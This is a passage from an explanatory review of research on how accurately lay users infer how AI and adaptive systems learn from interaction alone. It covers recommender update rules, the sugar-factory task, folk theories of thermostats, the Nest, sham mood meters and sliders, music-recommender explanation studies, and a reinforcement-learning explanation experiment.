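# How accurately lay users infer how AI systems learn, from interaction alone

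## What it means to infer how a system learns

Many AI systems change with use. A video app recommends more of what a person has watched, a chatbot keeps notes on earlier conversations, and a robot can learn a task from someone who demonstrates it. Most people who use these systems are lay users, who have no training in how the system works and no access to its internals. They still form beliefs about how it learns, and they act on them. They skip a video so that the app will recommend fewer like it, or correct a chatbot in the hope that it will not repeat a mistake. Research on such beliefs belongs mainly to human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and has older roots in cognitive psychology. It is hard to determine how accurate these beliefs are when users can observe only the system's behaviour.

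Suppose a person watches three cooking videos to the end on a video app and then seems to see more cooking videos than before. Most people would say that her watching caused the increase, and it may well have, but the cause could also be her search for a saucepan the day before, or the company may have promoted cooking to everyone that week. It is also possible that the number of cooking videos never rose and she has only begun to notice them. Even if her watching did cause an increase, she does not know how much each video counted, whether the effect will last until next month, whether it extends to baking or restaurant reviews, or how to undo it.

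### Mental models, folk theories and signals

Psychologists call the picture of the app in her head a mental model. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report John Carroll and Judith Olson wrote for the US National Research Council in the 1980s, defines it as an understanding of what a system contains and how it works, good enough that the user can "run" it by imagining an action and predicting the result. Carroll and Olson distinguish this from rote knowledge. Many users of a mainframe at the time could print their files by typing a memorised string of near-nonsense, without any theory of how the machine worked.

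A person's mental model of a system can leave out how the system works internally. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls a person can understand without knowing any thermodynamics.

A folk theory is looser. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, use French and Hancock's definition of it as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system", which guides how the person thinks about the system and what they do with it. It can include things that no diagram of the software would show, such as the belief that the company wants to keep viewers hooked. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often use the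 two terms interchangeably.

Both terms cover beliefs about what a system does and beliefs about how it came to do it, which are worth separating. A policy is what a system currently does in each situation. For the cooking viewer, the policy might be to make four in ten recommendations about food. An update rule is the procedure that turns a new signal into a change in the system. Learning dynamics is the wider term for how a system's behaviour changes with data, including which signals count, how much, how fast, for how long and for whom. Someone who has looked at her feed every evening for a year can know its policy very well and have no idea of its update rule.

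The signals may be explicit or implicit. An explicit signal is a deliberate instruction, such as a like or a press on "Not Interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watch time. YouTube's recommender used both as early as 2010, according to a technical description that Alvarado and colleagues summarise. Its explicit signals were likes, ratings and subscriptions, and its implicit signals were starting a video or watching a large part of it. The difference matters because users trying to work out what caused a recommendation will remember pressing a button, but probably not that a video ran on while they did something else, which may also have counted.

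### Five questions about a changing system

"Does she understand how the app learns?" bundles together several questions, and people do well at some of them and badly at others.

1. Is the system changing at all?
2. What does it do now?
3. What does it learn from?
4. How does it update? This takes in the size of each change, how soon it appears, how long it persists, and how far it generalises to other topics, situations or users.
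5. Where does the change sit, and who or what caused it?

Noticing a change may be hard. According to DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, changes on social platforms are often small, unexpected and irrelevant to what the user is doing at the time, and they happen inside a system that is already hard to explain. Users can also see a change where there is none, because a feed varies from one evening to the next even without any learning.

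The question of where a change sits needs some unpacking, because AI products can change in several places that look the same from outside.

| Where the change sits | What changes | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers inside the trained model, which an ordinary conversation leaves alone | Everyone who uses that version | Until the company trains or releases another version |
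| User profile | A record of one person's behaviour or estimated tastes | That user | As long as the service keeps and uses the record |
| Saved memory | Notes about a user, which the product stores outside the model and inserts into later prompts | That user | Until someone edits or deletes the notes |
| Current conversation | The text so far, which the model takes in before each reply | That user, in that conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of range |
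| Product settings | Instructions, defaults and limits around the model | Everyone who has those settings | Until the company or the user alters them |

Suppose a chatbot starts giving shorter answers. The user may have asked for brevity ten messages ago, or asked last month and the system may have saved a note about it. The company may have rewritten its instructions to the model or switched to a new model. The user would see the same short answers in each case, but the remedy would differ, and only some of these causes would affect other users.

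The 2010 version of YouTube's recommender treated two videos as similar when the same people tended to watch both within 24 hours, so a viewer's recommendations could also change because of what strangers had watched. Users tend to simplify such causes, and DeVito notes that they often conflate a change in an algorithm with the actions of the company as a whole.

### Why a few videos cannot settle the update rule

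A small calculation shows how little three cooking videos reveal. Let *s* be the share of cooking videos in the feed, starting at 0.10. Here are two simple update rules a designer might choose.

Rule A moves the share 20% of the way to 1 after each watch, and 20% of the way to 0 after each skip:

after a watch, new *s* = *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)

after a skip, new *s* = 0.8 × *s*

Rule B takes the average of all the viewer's past choices, with a watch counting as 1 and a skip as 0. So that the first choice does not swing the feed completely, the starting share of 0.10 carries the weight of four earlier choices:

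*s* = (4 × 0.10 + watches) ÷ (4 + watches + skips)

| What the viewer has done | Share under rule A | Share under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 watch | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 watches | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 3 watches | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 50 watches | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 50 watches, then 10 skips | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The rules agree at first because the first choice moves the share by the same fraction, one fifth, under both. Under rule A the fraction stays at one fifth. Under rule B it shrinks with each choice, to a sixth, then a seventh, and reaches 1/55 when the viewer makes her first skip after 50 watches. Older choices therefore soon lose their influence under rule A, but count as much as recent ones under rule B.

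After three watches the gap between them is about five percentage points. She cannot see that gap directly, because she sees only individual videos, and the number of cooking videos varies by chance from one session to the next. To tell a share of 0.54 from one of 0.49 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), she would have to count roughly 350 recommendations, and the feed would have to stop learning while she counted.

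More watching hardly helps her tell the rules apart, because fifty watches in a row fill her feed with cooking under either one. A long run of one behaviour followed by a run of the opposite would reveal the difference. Few people do this as an experiment, but they do it when they get tired of cooking. Four skips then bring cooking's share of the feed below half of its peak under rule A, while rule B needs 55. A viewer who expects rule A but has rule B will skip ten videos, see a feed that is still mostly cooking, and decide that skipping does nothing. Her conclusion is false but reasonable given the evidence she has. Real recommenders use many signals at once and are far more complicated than either rule, so if anything this calculation overstates her chances of inferring how the system learns.

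### Stating, predicting and steering

A researcher can test whether a user understands a system by asking her to state the rule, asking her to predict what the system will do next, or giving her a goal and seeing whether she can get the system to reach it. Published studies use all three methods and many others, including drawings and card sorting. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method rests on its own assumption about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

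The measures can come apart badly. The classic demonstration comes from two Oxford psychologists. In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control small computer simulations and then tested what they knew about them. In the best-known task the participant manages a sugar factory and chooses how many workers to employ, with the aim of holding output at a target, typically 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, print the equation behind it:

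output now = 2 × workers − previous output

Output is in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, both on a scale from 1 to 12, and on most trials a random component shifts the result by one step. Participants never see the equation. The last term makes the task hard because the same action has different effects depending on the current output. If output starts at 6,000 tons and a participant hires 700 workers, it rises to 8,000 (leaving the random component aside). Hiring 700 again brings it back to 6,000. Dienes and Fahey point out in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that the best strategy is to choose a workforce halfway between the current output and the target.

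With practice, people got better at controlling the factory but not at answering written questions that asked them to predict its next output. Telling them how the system worked improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk aloud as they worked. When asked to write down how they had controlled the factory, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words", according to Dienes and Berry's (1997) review, *Implicit learning*. Others gave the true but unhelpful answer that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

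Somebody who can steer a system she can neither describe nor predict may be relying on a look-up table, a store of particular situations and the responses that worked in them. Dienes and Fahey trained 20 volunteers on the factory for 80 trials and then showed them levels of output one at a time. The volunteers chose a suitable workforce 26% of the time for levels they had met in training and 7% of the time for new ones. A look-up table is much like the memorised print command, in that it gets results in familiar situations but contains no model of the system that the user could apply to unfamiliar ones.

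Buchner and colleagues found a more mundane reason why skill at steering and skill at predicting diverge. A person who hits the target early stays near it and sees little of the factory's other behavior, while a poor controller sees more of its range and learns more about it. Among 38 students, those who saw a wider variety of transitions in the second block of trials tended to spend less time on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37). In a second experiment, however, people who were given a new target in every block saw more of the system but answered fewer questions correctly.

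The cooking viewer is like the good controller. She has watched fifty cooking videos and skipped none, so she has the feed she wants but no evidence about what a skip does.

The stronger claim, that people who control a system better are worse at answering questions about it, should be treated with some caution. Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations between control and answers ranged from −0.80 to 0.21, and only one was reliably below zero by itself. In the 1995 replication with the 38 students, the correlation was −0.10, which is not reliably different from zero. The finding that practice improves control but leaves answers no better or worse does not depend on these correlations.

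Success at steering is also weak evidence of understanding because it can come from luck. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who ignored the factory's output and hired 900 workers every time, on the naive assumption that 900 workers would produce 9,000 tons. These players were on target in about 10 of 30 trials on average, while the real students managed 7.6 in their first block and about 9 in their second. The simulated players hit the target only because the task has a random component. Without it, hiring 900 workers would make output swing between 12,000 and 6,000 tons and never reach the target.

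The sugar factory does not learn, because its equation never changes. But its output depends on its past output, and that alone was enough to prevent most people from explaining how it worked. A feed that learns also depends on its past, and it has an update rule, hidden signals and a company that changes it on its own schedule. A simple rule is not always easier to predict than a complex one. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues with 25 ways of ranking a social media feed, people predicted some complex rankings well and failed to predict some simple ones.

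### Why so much research leaves accuracy alone

The large literature on folk theories mostly does not show how often users are right, partly because companies keep the details of their systems secret. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 middle-aged YouTube viewers in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany but chose not to measure the accuracy of their mental models, because there was no public model of YouTube for comparison. They could compare the viewers' beliefs with the company's general statements about what its recommender uses, such as watch time and likes, but those statements leave out how much each signal weighs and how the calculation works. The researchers add that even the people who train such systems cannot explain them completely.

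Many researchers study how users form and use theories about a system, rather than whether those theories are accurate. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 young people about who gets to see their posts, and had them lay out cards to show how they thought the platform decided. The interviewers told participants that there were no wrong answers and that they had no accurate model for comparison. They considered a folk theory good enough if it helped its owner reach a goal. DeVito went further in a seven-week study of 25 LGBTQ+ users, who can be seriously harmed if a post reaches the wrong relatives. She counted as a change any difference that a user perceived and believed might matter, and deliberately did not separate real changes from imagined ones. This suits her purpose because people adapt to what they believe, so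 an imagined change alters their behaviour as much as a real one.

Judging a belief by how useful it seems to the user works less well when the belief has consequences the user cannot see. Sanchez and colleagues mention a programmer who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files to keep out of a project's shared version history. The belief is easy to hold and may never cause visible trouble, so it would count as useful by this standard even while sensitive data goes to an outside company.

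To score the accuracy of a user's belief, researchers need to know how the system worked. Sometimes they built it themselves. Sometimes they can test it from outside with a sock-puppet audit, in which they run accounts and compare what each one receives, as several teams have done with TikTok. Occasionally, after users have already formed their theories, a company publishes a description of what it changed.

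## A learning thermostat and a mood meter that gave random scores

Users can misunderstand how a system adapts, or they can see adaptation in a system that never changes. The second error is easier to study because researchers can build a device that does not adapt and ask people whether it does. The ordinary thermostat is a good baseline for both errors. It doesn't learn, and how it works is public knowledge, yet many people use one for years with the wrong idea of what it does.

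### Two theories of an ordinary thermostat

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) found two folk theories of how thermostats work among people he interviewed in Michigan. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, a higher setting makes the furnace produce more heat per minute. A well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car. He said that when he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high and then turn it down again a little later.

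Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. If a furnace warms a house by 5°F an hour, the house takes two hours to go from 55°F to 65°F whether the dial is set to 65 or 85. People who hold the valve theory expect the house to reach 65°F sooner with the dial at 85.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. The evidence was thin and is now about 40 years old. Two of his 12 informants described the theory in full, and at least three described it in part. In a study of 38 new houses in Wales, 62% of residents thought that turning the dial all the way up would warm a cold house faster.

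The valve theory, though wrong, survives because it often leads people to do the right thing. People who hold it turn the heat up in cold weather. This should be pointless under the feedback theory, but in many houses draughts leave some rooms too cold unless someone turns the dial up. Someone who comes in from the snow still feels cold when the air reaches 65°F, because her clothes and the walls are still cold, so a higher setting for a while does make her comfortable sooner. The valve theory also correctly implies that a lower setting at night saves fuel, although the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat. One informant's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that reheating the house in the morning would use up all the fuel saved overnight.

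The valve theory has drawbacks too, since people who hold it fiddle with the dial and may forget to turn it back down. But nothing in normal use forces them to give it up. During the interview, Bill worked out a version of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

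### What the Nest took for a preference

A learning thermostat uses each turn of the dial as both a command and training data, so turning it up on Tuesday can also affect the heating on Wednesday, unlike with an ordinary thermostat. A valve theorist, who believes a higher setting warms the house faster, could set it to 85 for twenty minutes and end up with a device that heats the house to 85 at that hour every day.

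The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature built a temperature schedule from the changes people made, producing a first version in about a week and adapting it after that. A separate feature, Auto-Away, used a motion sensor and switched to an energy-saving temperature after about two hours without movement. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. Nine of the 19 main users designed or wrote software for a living, which made the group atypical and ought to have helped them work out how the thermostat learned.

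Several of the occupants correctly identified the main signal, which was their own changes to the temperature. According to Yang and Newman, this was the only behaviour the schedule learned from in the version they studied, though a white paper by Nest also mentions "other sensor data". The occupants struggled to work out how the device used these changes to update the schedule. One software developer did not know how much data it needed, how long it would take to pick up a new pattern, whether hourly changes would confuse it, or what happened when three people in a house all adjusted it. Another man could not tell whether the device had finished learning.

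The Nest could not distinguish a lasting preference from a temporary one. One man was happy with his in February 2012 but by August was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest added the change to its daily schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another owner constantly adjusted the thermostat in his first week because it was fun, without thinking that he was teaching it anything, and then found that its schedule was "all over the map".

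When the learning went wrong, some owners blamed themselves. The man with the chaotic schedule later deleted the temporary changes stored on the device. It then seemed to stop learning, which he decided was "probably my fault". Another owner noticed that Auto-Away no longer came on as often as he wanted. He suspected he had taught it not to by pressing the "still at home" button too many times. Months later he concluded instead that the thermostat was on the wrong wall. Either explanation fits what he saw, and without Nest's code neither he nor the researchers could tell which was right.

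Many occupants worked around the problem by editing the schedule by hand or checking it regularly for anything odd. The owner who had played with his Nest erased everything and then allowed himself at most three adjustments a day, so that it would have less to learn. One man, whose Auto-Away had let the house heat up while he was working in it, turned the feature off. He then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours in case the feature was still active. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he left Auto-Away off because he no longer trusted it.

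Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said it learned badly. People with steady routines may have been satisfied without understanding the device any better than the others did, since they would rarely give it a misleading example. Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag an adjustment as an exception, but point out that people may not know at the time that it is one.

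### A meter with nothing behind it

The opposite error is clearest in a small experiment reported in *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018). Participants used a web page to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge above the text moved as they typed. The page described the gauge as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was, but it moved at random each time they typed a word of more than four letters. This made the algorithm appear to skip short words such as "is" and "the". A slight bias in one direction made the needle drift slowly up or down over the whole text.

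The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. Only 12 people took part, and the researchers were still adjusting the page between the first four participants. No comparison group used a working meter, so it is unclear how much better one would have scored. The participants' comments are more informative than the median rating.

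Many participants tested the meter. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm treated family and trust as good things. This participant thought the meter was wrong overall but still believed they had found its rule. Others explained away its failures. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Another first called it "somewhat inaccurate" because one of the three events had been negative, then noted that the other two were very positive and settled on "rather accurate". A third admitted that the writing alone deserved a more neutral score but added that it had been a hard week, apparently believing that the meter had detected their actual mood.

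### Sliders that shuffled the feed

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider to set how popular the posts should be. For some participants the slider filtered posts by popularity, and for others it showed a random selection. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. Those who saw something they did not expect often blamed themselves, like the Nest owner who had deleted his settings.

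The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for a placebo. Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, run in 2023 with 762 people from a random sample of American households. Giving people a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the same scale, though most of them never used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. A follow-up with 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds also found little effect.

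Hsu and colleagues suggest that the way the feeds displayed posts partly explains the difference. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider gave users new posts to read. Their own feed scrolled endlessly, so the slider added much less. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments on a related effect, with 10,825 people. Letting people choose between equivalent options rarely made them feel more likely to get what they wanted. A sham control may fool some of the people who use it, but there is little reason to think that merely offering one fools users in general. Satisfaction is also an indirect measure, because a person can enjoy a feed without believing that she shaped it.

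### Why the tests seem to come out right

People tend to test a belief by looking for cases that should occur if it is true, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which participants have to discover a rule about sequences of numbers. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" tries 8, 10, 12 and hears that it fits. The actual rule is that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 50 would also fit, but she never tries it.

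The valve theory survives in the same way. Someone who holds it turns the dial to 85 and the house warms up, as it would have at 65, but she does not time both. For a similar reason, the viewer in the earlier example who watched only cooking videos could not tell two update rules apart. This strategy is reasonable when the thing a person is looking for is rare, because checking the places where it ought to appear is then close to the most informative thing she can do.

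Positive tests alone do not explain why people were fooled by the mood meter, however, because a random needle fails about half of them. It will rise for two happy words in a row about one time in four, so a few people will be fooled by luck, but anyone who keeps testing should discover that the meter doesn't work. The rest of the explanation depends on how people respond to the failed tests.

Suppose a working meter rises after 90% of happy words, and a random one after 50%. Each rise then multiplies the odds that the meter works by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and each fall divides them by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1). Someone who has just read that the algorithm assesses her writing might start with odds of four to one that the meter works. She tries six happy words and sees three rises and three falls.

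- If she counts all six, the odds become 4 × 1.8³ ÷ 5³, or about 0.19, which is more than five to one against the meter.
- If she counts the rises and excuses the falls, they become 4 × 1.8³, or about 23 to one in favour.

Some excuses are reasonable, because real systems also make mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a working version of the meter for *Progressive Disclosure*, trained on 6,249 diary entries with mood ratings, and its average error was still about 16 points on a 100-point scale. If a working meter rises after only eight happy words in ten, the same six results leave a fair-minded tester with roughly even odds that the meter works or is random. A fake system therefore takes longer to expose when real ones are less reliable. Typing the same sentence twice would be a better test, since a working meter should react the same way both times, but none of the comments the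 researchers quote describes anyone trying it.

Vague output is easier to justify. A needle somewhere left of centre can match the writing, the writer's mood that day, or the worst of the three events, and participants switched between these explanations as needed. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) found something similar with written predictions. They had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then read invented predictions about their own investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. The estimated validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was about 5.1 out of 7. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, so people were partly judging whether they liked what they read. People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones.

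### Newer tests, with mixed results

People still believe sham adaptation is real, at least when asked. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers falsely told them in one round that machine learning was correcting their movements, and in another that the mouse was adapting to their heart rate and sweat. The students expected to do much better with the supposed AI (about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the plain mouse). Their speed, accuracy and ratings of effort did not change, and differences in their usability ratings were not reliable.

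The interviews suggest that the deception lasted to the end of the task, although those scales suggest that it had worn off. Most students said that they had noticed the AI helping, a false belief that the questionnaires alone would not have revealed. One liked not having to make such large hand movements. A few wondered whether they had just had more practice, but none suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked directly about deception. In a study of animal-style training, people likewise thought that a pre-programmed dog was responding to them.

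People may also be right that a system is learning but wrong about what has improved. *PAIR* (2026) describes an AI companion that reads its user's emotions and remembers earlier conversations. Users rated it 5.37 out of 7 for learning over time, but the error in its emotion readings did not decline significantly during the study. The companion did recall events from users' lives, such as one user's new habit of going to a café after work, and they seem to have mistaken better recall for better understanding. However, nine users either noticed that their corrections had no lasting effect or eventually stopped making them.

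Users can also fail to notice real adaptation. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a system generated mental health exercises from what each user had written about their situation. Users rated these exercises no more personal than a control group rated theirs (3.39 against 3.40). Some did notice the connection, for instance when an exercise mentioned a topic from their course. But one exercise could mix personal steps with generic-seeming ones. One participant found the reflection questions relevant but thought the timer before them could have been for anybody.

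## Music recommenders, used with and without an explanation

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested how well people understood AuPair, an internet radio service the researchers had built, at the start and end of a five-day trial. The researchers taught half of the participants how AuPair chose songs and left the other half to work it out from use. This makes the study the closest test of what people learn from interaction alone. Yang and Newman could not show how much the Nest owners they interviewed had learned from months of use, because they did not test the owners' understanding or compare them with people who had received an explanation.

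### Five days with AuPair

A listener starts an AuPair station by naming an artist, and the service plays songs by similar artists. She can rate a song out of five or say why she dislikes it, for instance because it is too mellow. She can also tell the station to prefer or avoid songs that fit a description such as "garage rock", or never to play anything from the 1980s.

AuPair judged two artists to be similar if people described their music in similar words. When a listener asked for more of something, it gave the matching words more weight and searched again. It used a standard measure of a word's importance called tf-idf, which in its usual form is:

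weight = times the word appears in descriptions of the artist × log(all artists ÷ artists the word describes)

Rare words therefore count for more. Suppose "oldies" described 1,000 of AuPair's about 5,300 artists, and "Merseybeat", the style of the early Beatles, described 20. Each use of "Merseybeat" would then carry more than three times the weight of a use of "oldies". Someone who wants songs like the Beatles' would do better to ask for "Merseybeat", but to learn this from the music alone, she would have to try both words and compare the results.

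The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. All had the same 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty had a second 15-minute lesson on how AuPair found similar artists, where its descriptions came from and what it could extract from an audio file. Everyone then used the service as they liked, although the researchers asked for at least two hours of use and three stations.

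The test had six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. A right answer added that value to the score and a wrong one subtracted it, so scores ran from −24 to +24. Someone who guessed at random would average −3 if they reported the lowest confidence on every question and −12 if they reported the highest.

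The group with the longer lesson had significantly higher mental-model scores on the first day and again on the last. Neither group's average changed significantly in between. But after using AuPair, the people without the explanation were more confident that they understood the system. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, close to the 5.3 reported at the end by the group that had received the explanation.

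The gap between the groups is not very surprising, since the researchers planned the longer lesson to explain how the system responded to each control, and the questions were about those same controls. The other group's lack of improvement is more informative, but two hours is little compared with the years that people spend with a commercial service, and six questions could miss a small gain. Because the questions were about which action to take, they also did not test whether anyone knew how quickly a change would appear or how long it would last.

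Kulesza and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which people learned the main features of some systems, such as gesture recognisers, through repeated use. The difference may be that a gesture recogniser responds at once, so a person can try dozens of variations in a few minutes. A radio station responds by playing another song, so testing it takes longer.

More accurate mental models did not clearly lead to better playlists. Neither the longer lesson nor the final test score predicted how satisfied people were with the music. People whose scores improved more were more likely to think that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

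Kulesza and colleagues take this as evidence that improving a mental model helps people steer. The effect could also run the other way, since people may learn more about the controls from a station that responds well. They reply that people who made more adjustments improved more only if they had had the longer lesson (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.01 for the others). That fits their view, but it also fits people learning from experimenting once they know what to look for. AuPair's small library may also have affected satisfaction, since users could not hear songs it did not have, however well they understood the system.

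### How complete and how truthful an explanation should be

A person gave the lesson in the AuPair study, but a commercial service has to give its explanation on a screen, usually in a sentence. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked what such an explanation should contain. They distinguished between its soundness (how truthful each part is) and its completeness (how much of the system it covers).

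The researchers built a new recommender that started with five artists named by each participant. From about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, it found the 15 with the most similar tastes and drew 20 more artists from their listening. It then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Each tree voted on whether the participant would like a song. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight of the chosen songs with one of four sets of explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had picked it.

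| Explanation | How it accounted for a song | What else it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Several of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores, and the most trust |
| Complete but less sound | A single feature, such as danceability | The same | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |
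| Medium on both | One simplified tree | Ten similar listeners and the system's certainty | Mostly low scores |
| Sound but incomplete | Several of the real trees | Five similar listeners | Some of the worst scores |

The score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, although the researchers had expected the medium version to do best because the fullest one might overwhelm people. People with sound but incomplete explanations focused on the complicated trees and had little sense of the overall process. Oversimplifying also caused problems, because people noticed when an explanation seemed too simple to be true. One participant could not understand why the explanation kept returning to loudness and never mentioned energy.

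With only four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at most. The scoring may also favour fuller explanations, since they give people more correct things to repeat. Even the best score was only 8.4. More strikingly, every participant at some point thought the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although everyone had a full list of the features it used. One participant asked whether the computer knew the lyrics after reading the list several times. Participants also talked much more about features than about how the system combined them, and only people with the fullest explanation correctly described how it chose songs.

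A better understanding did not make people happier with the music here either. If anything, those with higher scores were slightly less satisfied.

### Three stories about the same random songs

People act on their beliefs about a recommender whether or not anyone has explained it to them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines "strategization" as changing one's behaviour to shape future recommendations.

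In their model, *U* is the enjoyment a user gets from responding to a piece of content in a particular way. A naive user chooses the response with the highest *U* now. A strategic user maximises total *U* over this and all later rounds, based on what she believes, rightly or wrongly, about how the algorithm will react. Suppose she would get 3 points from watching a cat video but expects the algorithm to then show her five more, each worth −1 point because she would find them tiresome. Watching would leave her 2 points worse off, so she scrolls past. If she believes the algorithm counts only likes, she can watch the video without liking it.

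To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or gave extreme results. Everyone listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers gave each person one of three descriptions:

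- The first group simply heard that they should carry on as they would on Spotify.
- The second heard that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes.
- The third heard that it would now pay more attention to dwell time, which is how long they spent on each song.

Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers were studying the general public's taste in music. All heard songs chosen at random, so nothing they did in either session affected which songs came next.

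The descriptions changed how many songs people rated. Those told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, about three more than the group given no description. Those told about dwell time rated 6.4, about three fewer than that group. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip three more songs within the first five seconds.

Some of this could be politeness, since people told that likes matter may press "like" to please the researchers. But politeness would not easily explain two of the results. The group told about dwell time pressed fewer buttons, although their instructions never mentioned buttons, and people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that nobody had mentioned, such as pause.

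Average listening time did not differ reliably between the three groups. People who were told that it mattered varied it slightly more from song to song, as would be expected if they were using it as a signal, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People pressed buttons more when they expected recommendations, whichever description they had read. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed that buttons count most. Participants also had only ten minutes, which limited how much they could signal through listening time, while pressing a button takes almost no effort.

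The experiment shows that beliefs about how a system learns affect the data people give it. It does not show that the beliefs are accurate, a question Cen and colleagues explicitly set aside, or that strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations. The researchers gave participants a description of the system, whereas users of a real service have to form their own.

Outside the experiment, some participants tried to steer recommenders in elaborate ways. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. To avoid being pigeonholed, another clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and sometimes left the room while a video played. The researchers counted 47% of participants as clearly describing something similar. That figure is rough because the survey question gave examples and ChatGPT sorted the answers, with results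 that varied a lot over ten attempts.

Such habits can backfire if the belief behind them is wrong. Someone who thinks only buttons count may dislike a song and let it finish. A service that relies on listening time could count that as approval. Companies can be misled too, since a new algorithm may get more likes because its users enjoy it more or because they are working harder to correct it.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

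Explanations might improve understanding more than satisfaction. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of understanding separately, using a game-playing agent. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn reward. It had finished training after 30,000 games, so participants studied a fixed policy. They were 124 students who had never taken an AI course and were not majoring in computer science, though about half studied engineering.

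At each of 14 points in the game, the agent had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies. Students predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which divided the agent's estimated score for each choice into types, such as damage to an enemy fort. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

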